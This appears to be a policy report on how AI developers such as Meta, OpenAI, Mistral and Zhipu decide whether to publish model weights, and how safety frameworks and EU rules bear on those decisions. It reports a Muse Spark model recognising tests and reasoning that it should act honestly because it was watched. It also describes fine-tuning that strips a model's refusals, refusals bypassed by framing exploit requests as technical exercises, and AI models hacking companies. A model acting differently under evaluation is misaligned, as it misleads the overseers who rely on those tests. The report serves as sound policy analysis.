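Meta's argument about marginal risk has considerable merit. If criminals can already do something with a free model, releasing a second model with the same ability may cause little extra harm, while withholding it deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool. An assessment that ignored what was already available would overstate the harm from each new model by including harm that would have happened anyway.

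However, marginal risk is the difference between two situations, so it depends on which baseline someone chooses. Suppose that 5 in 100 attempts at some attack succeed without AI, 25 succeed with the best model already available for download, and 27 would succeed with a new one. The new model adds 2 successful attacks per 100 attempts compared with what is available today, and 22 compared with a world without AI. The first figure is a better guide to what this release would change, and the second measures how much danger AI has added in total.

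A company that always uses the latest available models as its baseline can approve a long series of releases, each slightly more dangerous than the last, without ever finding a significant increase. For example, ten increases of 2 points add up to 20. A fixed baseline prevents this, but it can lead a company to withhold a model even when withholding it would protect almost nobody.

Several frameworks use a fixed baseline for at least some of their thresholds. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Google DeepMind's framework, in the version that METR quoted in December 2025, measures added harm from such weapons against a baseline without generative AI. With a fixed baseline, a rival's release does not lower the added risk measured for a new model.

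### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta moved to a fixed baseline in April 2026. An outcome now counts as net new if people could not bring it about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". In several cyber scenarios, Meta likewise compares the cost or speed of an attack with what would be possible without frontier AI. Meta also replaced "uniquely enable" as its main standard. A model now reaches the high level if it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in it.

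| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate (now "moderate or lower") | No significant help towards a scenario: release | Could not substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy |
| High | Significant help, but does not enable a scenario: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate |
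| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario, with no adequate safeguard: stop development | Further development could substantially contribute, or deployment could uniquely enable a scenario with no adequate safeguard: continue only if the risks are acceptable |

In the corporate break-in example, the rival's earlier release no longer lowers the risk rating of Meta's model. The model is a material factor in the attack whether or not the attacker had an alternative, so it is rated at least high risk. Meta may publish the weights only after showing that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, even against an attacker who retrains the model. Fine-tuning can undo those safeguards, so Meta would probably have to keep this model closed.

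Meta's change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models may weaken its commitment for hosted models. The difference is smaller than it looks from the labels, because the 2025 text also called for safeguards that would reduce a high risk to moderate. The change matters even less for open weights, because the safeguards that could justify deploying a high-risk model mostly require a hosted service. The critical level has changed more, since Meta can now keep developing such a model with safeguards in place, where it had previously promised to stop.

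The new text is also much more specific about testing. If Meta is considering an open release, it trains the model further in the dangerous field to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. For cyberattacks, the first tests are simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it high and holds back the planned deployment until it has run harder tests, such as an attack on a realistic network of several machines.

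Meta rates each form of deployment separately. For example, if a model solved 70% of the puzzles with the tools available to API customers and 80% after fine-tuning, Meta could sell access to it through the API as a moderate-risk model, but it would fail the first test for open release. To later publish the weights of a model it had launched as closed, Meta would also have to update its public report on the model's risks. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which accompanied the new framework, Meta says its standards apply to open, API and closed releases.

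One of the new tests works poorly for open weights. As an illustration, Meta proposes accepting the risk from a model with dangerous biological knowledge if the model gives safe answers to at least 80% of dangerous questions, and to at least 40% when the questioner uses known tricks. These figures measure refusals, which Wallace and colleagues reduced almost to zero. A model that met both targets at release could therefore fail both after an attacker retrained it. Meta says it may set a higher bar where the way a model is deployed adds risk, but it doesn't give a separate figure for open weights.

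Meta also closed a loophole in the framework's scope. The introduction to the 2025 text covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, as the Seoul commitments do, but its glossary covered only models that exceeded them. Under the glossary's definition, a company slightly behind its rivals had no frontier models to assess. The 2026 definition covers any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, as well as any model likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models, even if rivals' models are more capable still.

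The framework still takes other developers' models into account. The "uniquely enable" test remains one of two ways for a model to reach the critical level. Meta still compares each new model with similar ones from other developers, and under its glossary, the control group in a study still has access to existing AI models. If such a study found that the new model gave no extra help, Meta would have to decide whether to give more weight to that result or to the fixed baseline. But no clause expressly lets Meta relax its requirements because a competitor has done so.

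### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Under OpenAI's framework, releasing weights can make an earlier risk assessment out of date, even if the model stays the same. The company must then reassess the model, including tests with fine-tuning. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for example by giving a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon. OpenAI may deploy a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. The framework doesn't explicitly forbid releasing the weights of such a model, but it would be very hard to find safeguards that met this condition.

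The company applied these rules to gpt-oss-120b in the summer of 2025. According to Wallace and colleagues, developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. Readers could learn little from this about what an attacker could turn the model into. The researchers therefore played the part of an attacking team with technical skill, good training software and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

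The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, to improve it in two fields. For biology it practised relevant problems with a web browser, and for cybersecurity it practised hacking challenges. They did not try to improve its ability to do AI research, the third field that OpenAI's framework tracks, because they judged it too far below the High level for fine-tuning to raise it that far.

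They compared the result with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High in both fields. They also compared it with the best competing open-weight models, all from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It did better than human experts on some written questions but was well behind them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, it did worse than o3.

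The comparison with open models was closer. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of them in biology, but often by very little. It roughly equalled Kimi K2 on one test, slightly beat R1-0528 on another and was statistically level with all three other models on a third. It had a clear lead only on the fourth. In SecureBio's tests it scored about three to five points higher than R1-0528 with a web browser. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add a "minimal marginal risk".

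OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the evidence and agreed that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The company also decided that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It published the weights on 5 August 2025.

This test was much more demanding than counting refusals. The researchers compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with rival models that they had not fine-tuned in the same way and that an attacker could still improve. This apparent flaw makes the conclusion more cautious, because the real gap was probably smaller than the measured one.

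A more serious problem is that the test result can become outdated. OpenAI's framework describes any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use models. The "worst case" for gpt-oss was the worst that OpenAI could produce in the summer of 2025, and later discoveries can make the same weights more dangerous.

The two questions OpenAI asked also don't carry the same weight. The first, whether the model reaches High, depends mostly on the model, while the second, whether it advances the open frontier, depends on what others have released. Both answers favoured release, so OpenAI did not have to decide which mattered more. If the model had reached High when an equally dangerous one was already available for download, the first answer would have counted against release and the second in favour of it.

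### The other frameworks

The remaining companies' requirements for publishing weights are harder to determine. METR compared the frameworks as they stood in December 2025 under nine headings, none of which covers rules for open release. All twelve frameworks except Naver's include measures to secure model weights, but these are meant to prevent theft.

Still, the comparison shows which frameworks have the parts that a release rule would need: a threshold, conditions under which the company will not deploy, a way to find out what the model can do at its most dangerous, and a timetable that puts the tests early enough to affect the release decision.

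| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Testing for full capability | Timetable for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA | No | No | No | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No | No |

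The two companies with none of the four, NVIDIA and Cohere, both release the weights of their main models. NVIDIA sorts models partly by intended use. This works less well for downloadable weights than for a product with a known customer, because whoever downloads the weights decides how to use them. Cohere concentrates on harms such as malware, insecure code and unlawful discrimination. These are real problems for the businesses that buy its models, but most are not catastrophes that would justify withholding a model.

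G42 also releases its main models and has all four parts, so openness alone does not explain the gaps. Under its framework, a model needs much stronger safeguards once it reaches the thresholds for biological threats or offensive cyber capabilities. xAI, which has released the weights of older models, relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, but its framework describes these as measures the company "may utilize", which commits it to little.

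A "yes" in the table does not mean that a company fine-tunes its models before an open release. A framework marked "no" may still address the subject, for example in a rule on weights under a heading that METR did not use. Google revised its framework in April 2026, so its rules may have changed since the comparison.

### If a competitor goes first

OpenAI's framework has a passage headed "Marginal risk" that covers what happens if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. Such a release could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own precautions would achieve less. OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area of capability.

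To use the clause, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's, and it must share information to support that claim. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarizes the clause for the public, stating that the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

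Suppose a competitor publishes the weights of a model that can automate serious cyberattacks, and OpenAI offers a similar model only to customers whose identity it has checked. Under the clause, OpenAI might drop the identity checks but keep its filters and monitoring, since criminals can already use the competitor's model. It would have a much weaker case for publishing its own weights, because anyone could then retrain either model and OpenAI could hardly claim to be more protective. The condition designed to prevent a race to the bottom therefore makes the clause more useful for relaxing safeguards on a hosted service than for justifying an open release.

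Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI can therefore make some adjustments through its normal process, where the clause's requirement of a public announcement does not obviously apply.

The best argument for competitor clauses is that restraint should achieve something. If a dangerous ability is freely available, a company that strictly controls the same ability in its own models may inconvenience security researchers and lose customers, perhaps to the less careful rival, without stopping any criminals. A written clause also has an advantage over an unwritten one, because companies under commercial pressure will be tempted to relax their rules anyway, and OpenAI has at least said in advance that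 it would have to explain doing so.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice, does not require robust protection against theft for models that are inferior to those already available for download. Guarding such a model closely would make little sense because a thief could download a better one for free.

The clause on adjusting requirements drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published the new framework in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The obvious objection is that it ties a careful company's standards to those of a careless one. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the competitor, but that requires very little if the competitor has almost no safeguards. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is stricter, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has been met.

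The clause also rests on the assumption that a second dangerous system adds little to the first. That is sometimes true, but the second system may be cheaper, more reliable or better at a step where the first fails, and attackers can use both. Two models with the same score on a hacking test may find different flaws. A fair assessment would have to consider what the two models can do together, as well as whether the competitor's model has crossed the same threshold.

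Open weights add a further difficulty, because a competitor's release may be easier to undo than one's own. If the competitor runs its model as a hosted service, it can add filters the following week, or a government can order it to. A company that had responded by relaxing the safeguards on its own hosted service could tighten them again, but published weights would remain available after the reason for releasing them had gone.

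OpenAI may still change the clause. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was rewriting the whole framework because it no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds two weeks later, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. gpt-oss had stayed below High, the level beneath Critical.

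## What did Meta and Mistral do with the weights of their strongest models?

Until 2025 Meta let anyone download the best models it offered. Since April 2026 it has kept its strongest model closed and released the weights of weaker ones. Mistral has moved unevenly in the opposite direction. In early 2024 it sold its best model only as a service, and in October 2026 it published the weights of Mistral Large 4. Meta, which unlike Mistral has a public safety framework, has become the more cautious of the two, but little of what it has said suggests that the framework is the reason.

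### Meta from Llama to Muse

Meta launched its open Llama models in February 2023. Outside developers built on them, which gave Meta influence over the field even while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*). In a 2024 blog post, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open source would spread the benefits of AI and stop a few companies from holding all the power. On a podcast that year, he also said that a significant change in AI capabilities might make it unsafe to release a model openly (Fortune, 2025). He sounded more cautious in a policy paper in the summer of 2025, and The Decoder concluded that Meta did not seem to plan to release its most advanced AI.

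The break came with Muse, the family of models that Meta built after reorganising its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs.

| Model | Launch | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Published at launch |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Not published |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | Published on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | 10 August 2026 | Published at launch |
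| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | Undecided at launch |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Not published as of 21 October |

The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one score, gave Muse Spark 52, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick a year earlier. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. Meta stopped publishing its best weights just as it caught up with the leaders, when its model was more valuable commercially and potentially more dangerous than any Llama. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said at the time that the company had "plans to open-source future versions".

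On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, and promised to publish those of Muse Spark 1.2. It had launched 1.2 as a closed model only five days earlier (Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*). Muse Spark 1.2 was then the most advanced model Meta had on the market, but by the time Meta published its weights in October, it had launched two stronger models. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, it had not decided whether to open that model (Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It also did not say what it would do with the weights of Muse Wonder, which it presented as a match for ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). On 21 October Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported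 that Meta wanted to keep Muse Wonder proprietary.

Muse Spark Open is still a substantial release. It has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them at each step, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) calls it the strongest American open model by quite some margin. He adds that without it and another American model announced that week, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

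### The reasons Meta gave

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives no reason for keeping the weights closed, but it cites the framework as grounds for launching the hosted service. The company reported that Muse Spark was within safe margins on every severe risk Meta had measured, "given its deployment context".

That qualification could have supported a safety argument for withholding the weights. Meta credited the model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons partly to guardrails in the surrounding system, which someone who downloads the model can leave out. For cyberattacks, by contrast, Meta judged that the model lacked the necessary ability to act on its own, which would also be true of a downloaded copy, at least until someone trained it further. Meta could have argued that an open release would fail its biology test, but it did not do so in the announcement.

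Other explanations for the closure are easier to find. The Decoder suggested that Meta's enormous spending on computing and staff had to start paying for itself. Zuckerberg hinted at an organisational reason in August, when he wrote that Meta would resume releasing some open models "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running" (quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). That would mean the pause had more to do with rebuilding a team than with danger.

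The August remark comes from a 6,500-word essay that Zuckerberg published on the day of the Glimmer release. Its main argument is that the greatest risk from AI is one company or government controlling too much of it. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others discuss. He also argued that any policy delaying American releases, even by a month, could let foreign models get ahead. He opposed restricting access to foreign open models and wanted Washington to remove the hurdles facing American ones, so that American models would be the best in the world.

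One of those hurdles concerns distillation, or training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Trump administration had promised to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Zuckerberg defended the practice, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). Meta had itself distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark.

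The argument about concentrated power has some merit, because people who depend on a hosted model can lose access to it or find that its owner has changed it, and a published model gives them an alternative. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that wide access helps people defend themselves against AI-assisted hacking. But he objected that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open.

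But the same argument doesn't fit well with what Meta released. If the danger is that a few companies hold the most powerful models, publishing a weaker one reduces it only a little, and the case for openness should be strongest for Muse Wonder. Kitson notes that Zuckerberg also suggested on a podcast that competitors keeping their most powerful models secret could be dangerous. Meta evidently gave more weight to some other consideration when it decided what to do with its own best model.

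The competition with China explains more of the pattern. Meta can compete for developers who now use Chinese open models by publishing a model that is nearly as good, without giving away its best one. Wang told Bloomberg, as relayed by Kitson, that he expected open-source AI to dominate and wanted its centre of gravity to stay in the United States. He expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open too, and welcomed this. His aim is therefore to have the world build on American models, not to keep the technology from a rival, which publishing weights would make harder.

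In the same remarks, Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. This is the closest Meta has come to giving safety as a reason for withholding weights. Kitson does not connect this brief statement to the framework or to any threshold that Muse Wonder had reached.

A company might keep its newest model closed and open an older one for either safety or revenue, so Meta's releases so far don't show which motive is behind them. If Meta held back an old model that no longer earned much but was still dangerous to release, its framework would be the more likely reason. Meta could also settle the question by publishing the risk rating that Muse Wonder would receive for an open release, since its framework rates each form of deployment separately.

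The framework also leaves much of the decision to Wang. Under the April 2026 text, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign a model's risk level, and either of them may approve its deployment. Zuckerberg promised in August that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases met them. If the board uses this power, it would be a check on executives who want to launch a product. When Meta announced Muse Spark Open two months later, it did not mention a board review.

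### What Meta tested before opening Muse Spark

For the October release, Meta did cite its framework. It evaluated the model for the most severe risks, and the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta also trained the model further for safety. Meta engineers explain in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that this was meant to make the model harder to misuse when it runs without the guardrails of a hosted service.

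This extra training should help against casual misuse, but it offers much less protection against someone prepared to retrain the model, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed. Meta's engineers also made retraining easier on the day of the release by adding support for Muse Spark Open to TorchTitan, a free tool for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This support has an ordinary purpose, since customising a model is one of the main reasons to want its weights, but it makes Meta's tests of the retrained model far more important than its tests of refusals.

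Meta's April framework requires tests of a retrained model before an open release, but the October announcement gives only the overall conclusion and the statement that the results "demonstrate strong safeguards". That leaves two possibilities. Muse Spark Open may have stayed at moderate risk even after Meta trained it to be dangerous, in which case the framework plainly allowed the release. Or it may have reached high risk and been brought back to moderate by its safeguards, which would be hard to defend since users can remove those safeguards.

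Meta put detailed results in the model card, the document that accompanies the download, and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon". In its April framework, Meta promises a report on each major release "in a timely manner" and a prompt update when a closed model becomes open. A short delay may satisfy that wording, but if outsiders spot a mistake in the report, it will be too late to change the release. OpenAI, by contrast, published its worst-case study of gpt-oss together with the weights.

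It is also uncertain whether Meta applied the April rules. In October it referred to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", while the April document is called the "Advanced AI Scaling Framework". Meta may only have renamed the framework, but it could also have changed the thresholds.

Two findings about earlier Muse models make the full report more important. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that a version of the original Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. The model often reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. Meta investigated and found early signs that this awareness affected behaviour in a small number of alignment tests, none related to dangerous abilities, and decided that the problem did not justify delaying the launch. If a model behaves better when tested, its safeguards could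 look stronger than they are, although this matters less for tests in which Meta has deliberately trained the model to do its worst.

By August, AI models had hacked other companies on at least three occasions, and a Meta model was responsible for one, according to Chan and Ortutay. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, cited the incidents when he asked why Meta thought anyone could control something much smarter. Meta had reported in April that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to carry out its cyber scenarios. Under its framework, Meta is supposed to update its report on a model after a major incident. One intrusion does not prove that a model has crossed Meta's cyber threshold, which requires success against realistic, well-defended targets.

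Meta offered Muse Spark 1.2 as a hosted model for ten weeks before it published the weights, which gave it time to observe how people used and misused the model. This was in effect a staged release, whether or not Meta planned it that way. However, Zuckerberg had promised in the first week to release the weights, before Meta had announced any test results for the open version. Meta could have broken the promise if the tests had gone badly, but it would have lost some credibility.

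According to Meta's engineers, the open model, Muse Spark 1.2, shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3, so the two differ in their later training. An outsider with enough computing power could try to close part of that gap. Muse Spark 1.3 is therefore a better starting point than 1.2 for estimating the worst that someone could do with the published weights.

### Mistral's best models

Mistral has alternated between releasing and withholding the weights of its strongest models. It kept the first Mistral Large closed in February 2024, then published the weights of Mistral Large 2 that July under a licence for research and other non-commercial use. In May 2025 it offered Mistral Medium 3 only as a service. That December it released Mistral Large 3 under a licence that also allows commercial use. In October 2026 it published the weights of Large 4 about three weeks after announcing the model.

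Commercial strategy explains these changes at least as well as safety does. A more capable model is usually riskier to publish, yet Mistral released Large 3 and Large 4 after withholding the weaker Medium 3. Kitson describes Large 4 as a challenge to Chinese dominance among open-weight models, and Meta made a similar argument for Muse Spark Open. Lambert notes that Mistral had announced its scores but not yet published its weights when Meta released a stronger open model.

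Mistral has said far less than Meta about severe risks. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral still had no published safety framework. Four months later, Mistral released Large 4 and advertised the model's ability to find security flaws.

Commitment IV depends on a company's own threshold, so without a framework from Mistral, nobody outside the company can tell whether publishing Large 4 broke it. Critics can accuse Mistral of failing to write a framework, but not of releasing a model that the framework would have ruled out. Meta has published a framework, so critics can check Muse Spark Open against it. The voluntary pledge therefore creates an awkward incentive to publish nothing, because a company that does so avoids the more serious charge.

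### Where Europe's open-source exemption ends

The European Union's AI Act could in principle do what the pledge did not, because it is legally binding. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on their models. Article 53 exempts open-source models from some of these duties unless they pose "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most capable models that is large enough to affect society as a whole.

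The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the figure in Meta's framework. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a developer whose model exceeds this threshold must test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties apply whether or not the developer publishes the weights.

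Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, argues that the exemption rewards the split Meta chose in October. Kitson also presents Muse Spark Open as a way to take advantage of the exemption. The benefit to Meta is doubtful, however. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). With 42 billion active parameters, the model would need about 250 billion operations per token and would pass 10^25 operations after about 40 trillion tokens. That is a large but plausible amount of training data for a model of this kind, and Meta's later reinforcement learning would add more operations.

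The licence is another obstacle, because the exemption is for models that people may freely use, change and share, and Meta released Muse Spark Open under a licence with "limited commercial terms". Muse Glimmer fits the exemption much better, since it is far smaller and has a standard open-source licence. The exemption may have made Glimmer slightly cheaper to release, but it probably had little effect on which large model Meta chose to open.

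### What the Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for complying with the Act on 10 July 2025. Mistral signed it that year. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, called Europe's approach to AI flawed. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to demonstrate its compliance in some other way, and the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it fails.

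The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only models with systemic risk. A company that signs must write a safety framework that sets out risk levels, the safeguards for each, and the criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. It has to finish the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and notify the EU's AI Office of it.

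Before release, the company assesses the model for at least four dangers: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If any risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It may release the model only when all the risks are acceptable. As under the Seoul pledge, the company chooses how much risk it will accept, but it must choose before it knows how the model performs and give its reasons to a regulator.

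An open-weight model with systemic risk goes through the same process as a closed one. The Code also requires safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the company plans to distribute the model, which makes the standard considerably harder to meet for open weights. The duty to protect weights from theft ends when the company publishes them, much as it does in the Seoul text. Developers must keep monitoring a model after release. This is straightforward for a hosted service, but an open-weight developer has to rely largely on what other people report.

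The Act also partly closes the loophole for developers who are a few months behind. Like the Seoul pledge, it links systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but its threshold of 10^25 operations does not rise when a rival releases a better model. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold, to let developers contest the presumption, and to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier. These changes would exempt many harmless models, but could again let a capable open-weight model six months behind the leaders escape the rules.

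### Documents for the regulator

Mistral Large 4 almost certainly falls under the Code's safety chapter. Mistral trained it on 3,800 chips. If each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for recent hardware, they would reach 10^25 operations in about a month. Mistral would then have needed a finished framework by 15 October 2026, two weeks before it published the weights. That framework now exists if the company kept its promise under the Code.

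The public may never see it. CSET found that the Code asks companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market. Even then, a company has to publish only what is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Mistral could therefore argue that it did not have to publish anything because stronger models were already on sale in Europe. This applies the marginal-risk argument to disclosure, and it has the same weakness when the stronger models are behind filters.

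Meta, by contrast, published its first framework in February 2025, five months before the Code appeared, and a more detailed one after refusing to sign it. Legal pressure may have contributed to the newer framework, but readers can at least compare it with what Meta releases.

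## What did Zhipu do when its open-weight models became strong at hacking?

Zhipu AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without a safety framework or any cyber test results of its own. The next version, GLM-5.3, was so good at hacking that in August the company held the weights back for two weeks while security partners tested the model, and then published them. The delay fulfilled part of what Zhipu had agreed to in the Seoul commitments, but the company still had no framework and does not seem to have told the public what test result would have stopped the release.

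### GLM-5.2

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019. The company, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, was the only Chinese one among the first sixteen signatories, and METR lists it among the six that promised a framework and did not publish one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, reports in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that Zhipu had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but that its market value rose about tenfold after it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, to $65 billion by mid-July. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* links investors' enthusiasm that summer to GLM-5.2, which had come closer to the leading American models.

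Zhipu's founder, Jie Tang, announced GLM-5.2 on 13 June with the slogan "Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone". The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) notes that the announcement came without benchmark results, technical details or weights. The weights followed on 16 June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*. Zhipu published no safety framework for the model and did not answer TechCrunch's questions about it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The company also reported no results on the model's hacking ability or safeguards, so outsiders had to measure both after the release.

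CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran the model on its own servers. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in cybersecurity.

One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets a faulty copy of V8 together with the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The test measures its progress with 16 markers, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the markers, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for its Mythos Preview, both tested with their outer filters switched off.

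Britain's AI Security Institute compared release dates more systematically in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The attack had 32 steps, and the institute thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The estimate of four to seven months comes from these two results. In the institute's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

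The estimate relies on only two open models, the other being DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so the narrowing may partly reflect which models happened to be released. The institute gives less weight to the network result because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. A run also doesn't show whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or for lack of planning. However, the institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

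The institute cares about the gap because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them too. Attackers also gain from the low price of open models. On tasks that both models always solved, the institute estimated that GLM-5.2 cost it about $6 a task and Opus 4.6 about $15. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had reported the same worry among security researchers within ten days of the release.

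Two tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards produced results that seem to conflict. The model refused most of the thirty openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, the nonprofit that graded the published frameworks. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

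The likely explanation is that GLM-5.2 had learned to refuse requests that state a harmful purpose, which a competent attacker does not need to do. In another CAISI test, testers asked the model to build working attacks step by step, as a technical exercise, and it refused none of the ten tasks.

### Two weeks in August

On Friday 14 August, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Zhipu wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" during the later stages of training.

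Zhipu can only have been partly surprised. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from further training, which included practice on cyber tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Zhipu meant to make the model better at finding flaws, but the model's skill at turning a flaw into a working attack grew far more than Zhipu had intended.

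Zhipu's own scores fit that account. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2. That effectively tied it with Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. On ExploitBench, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, still well behind Fable 5 at 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.5%.

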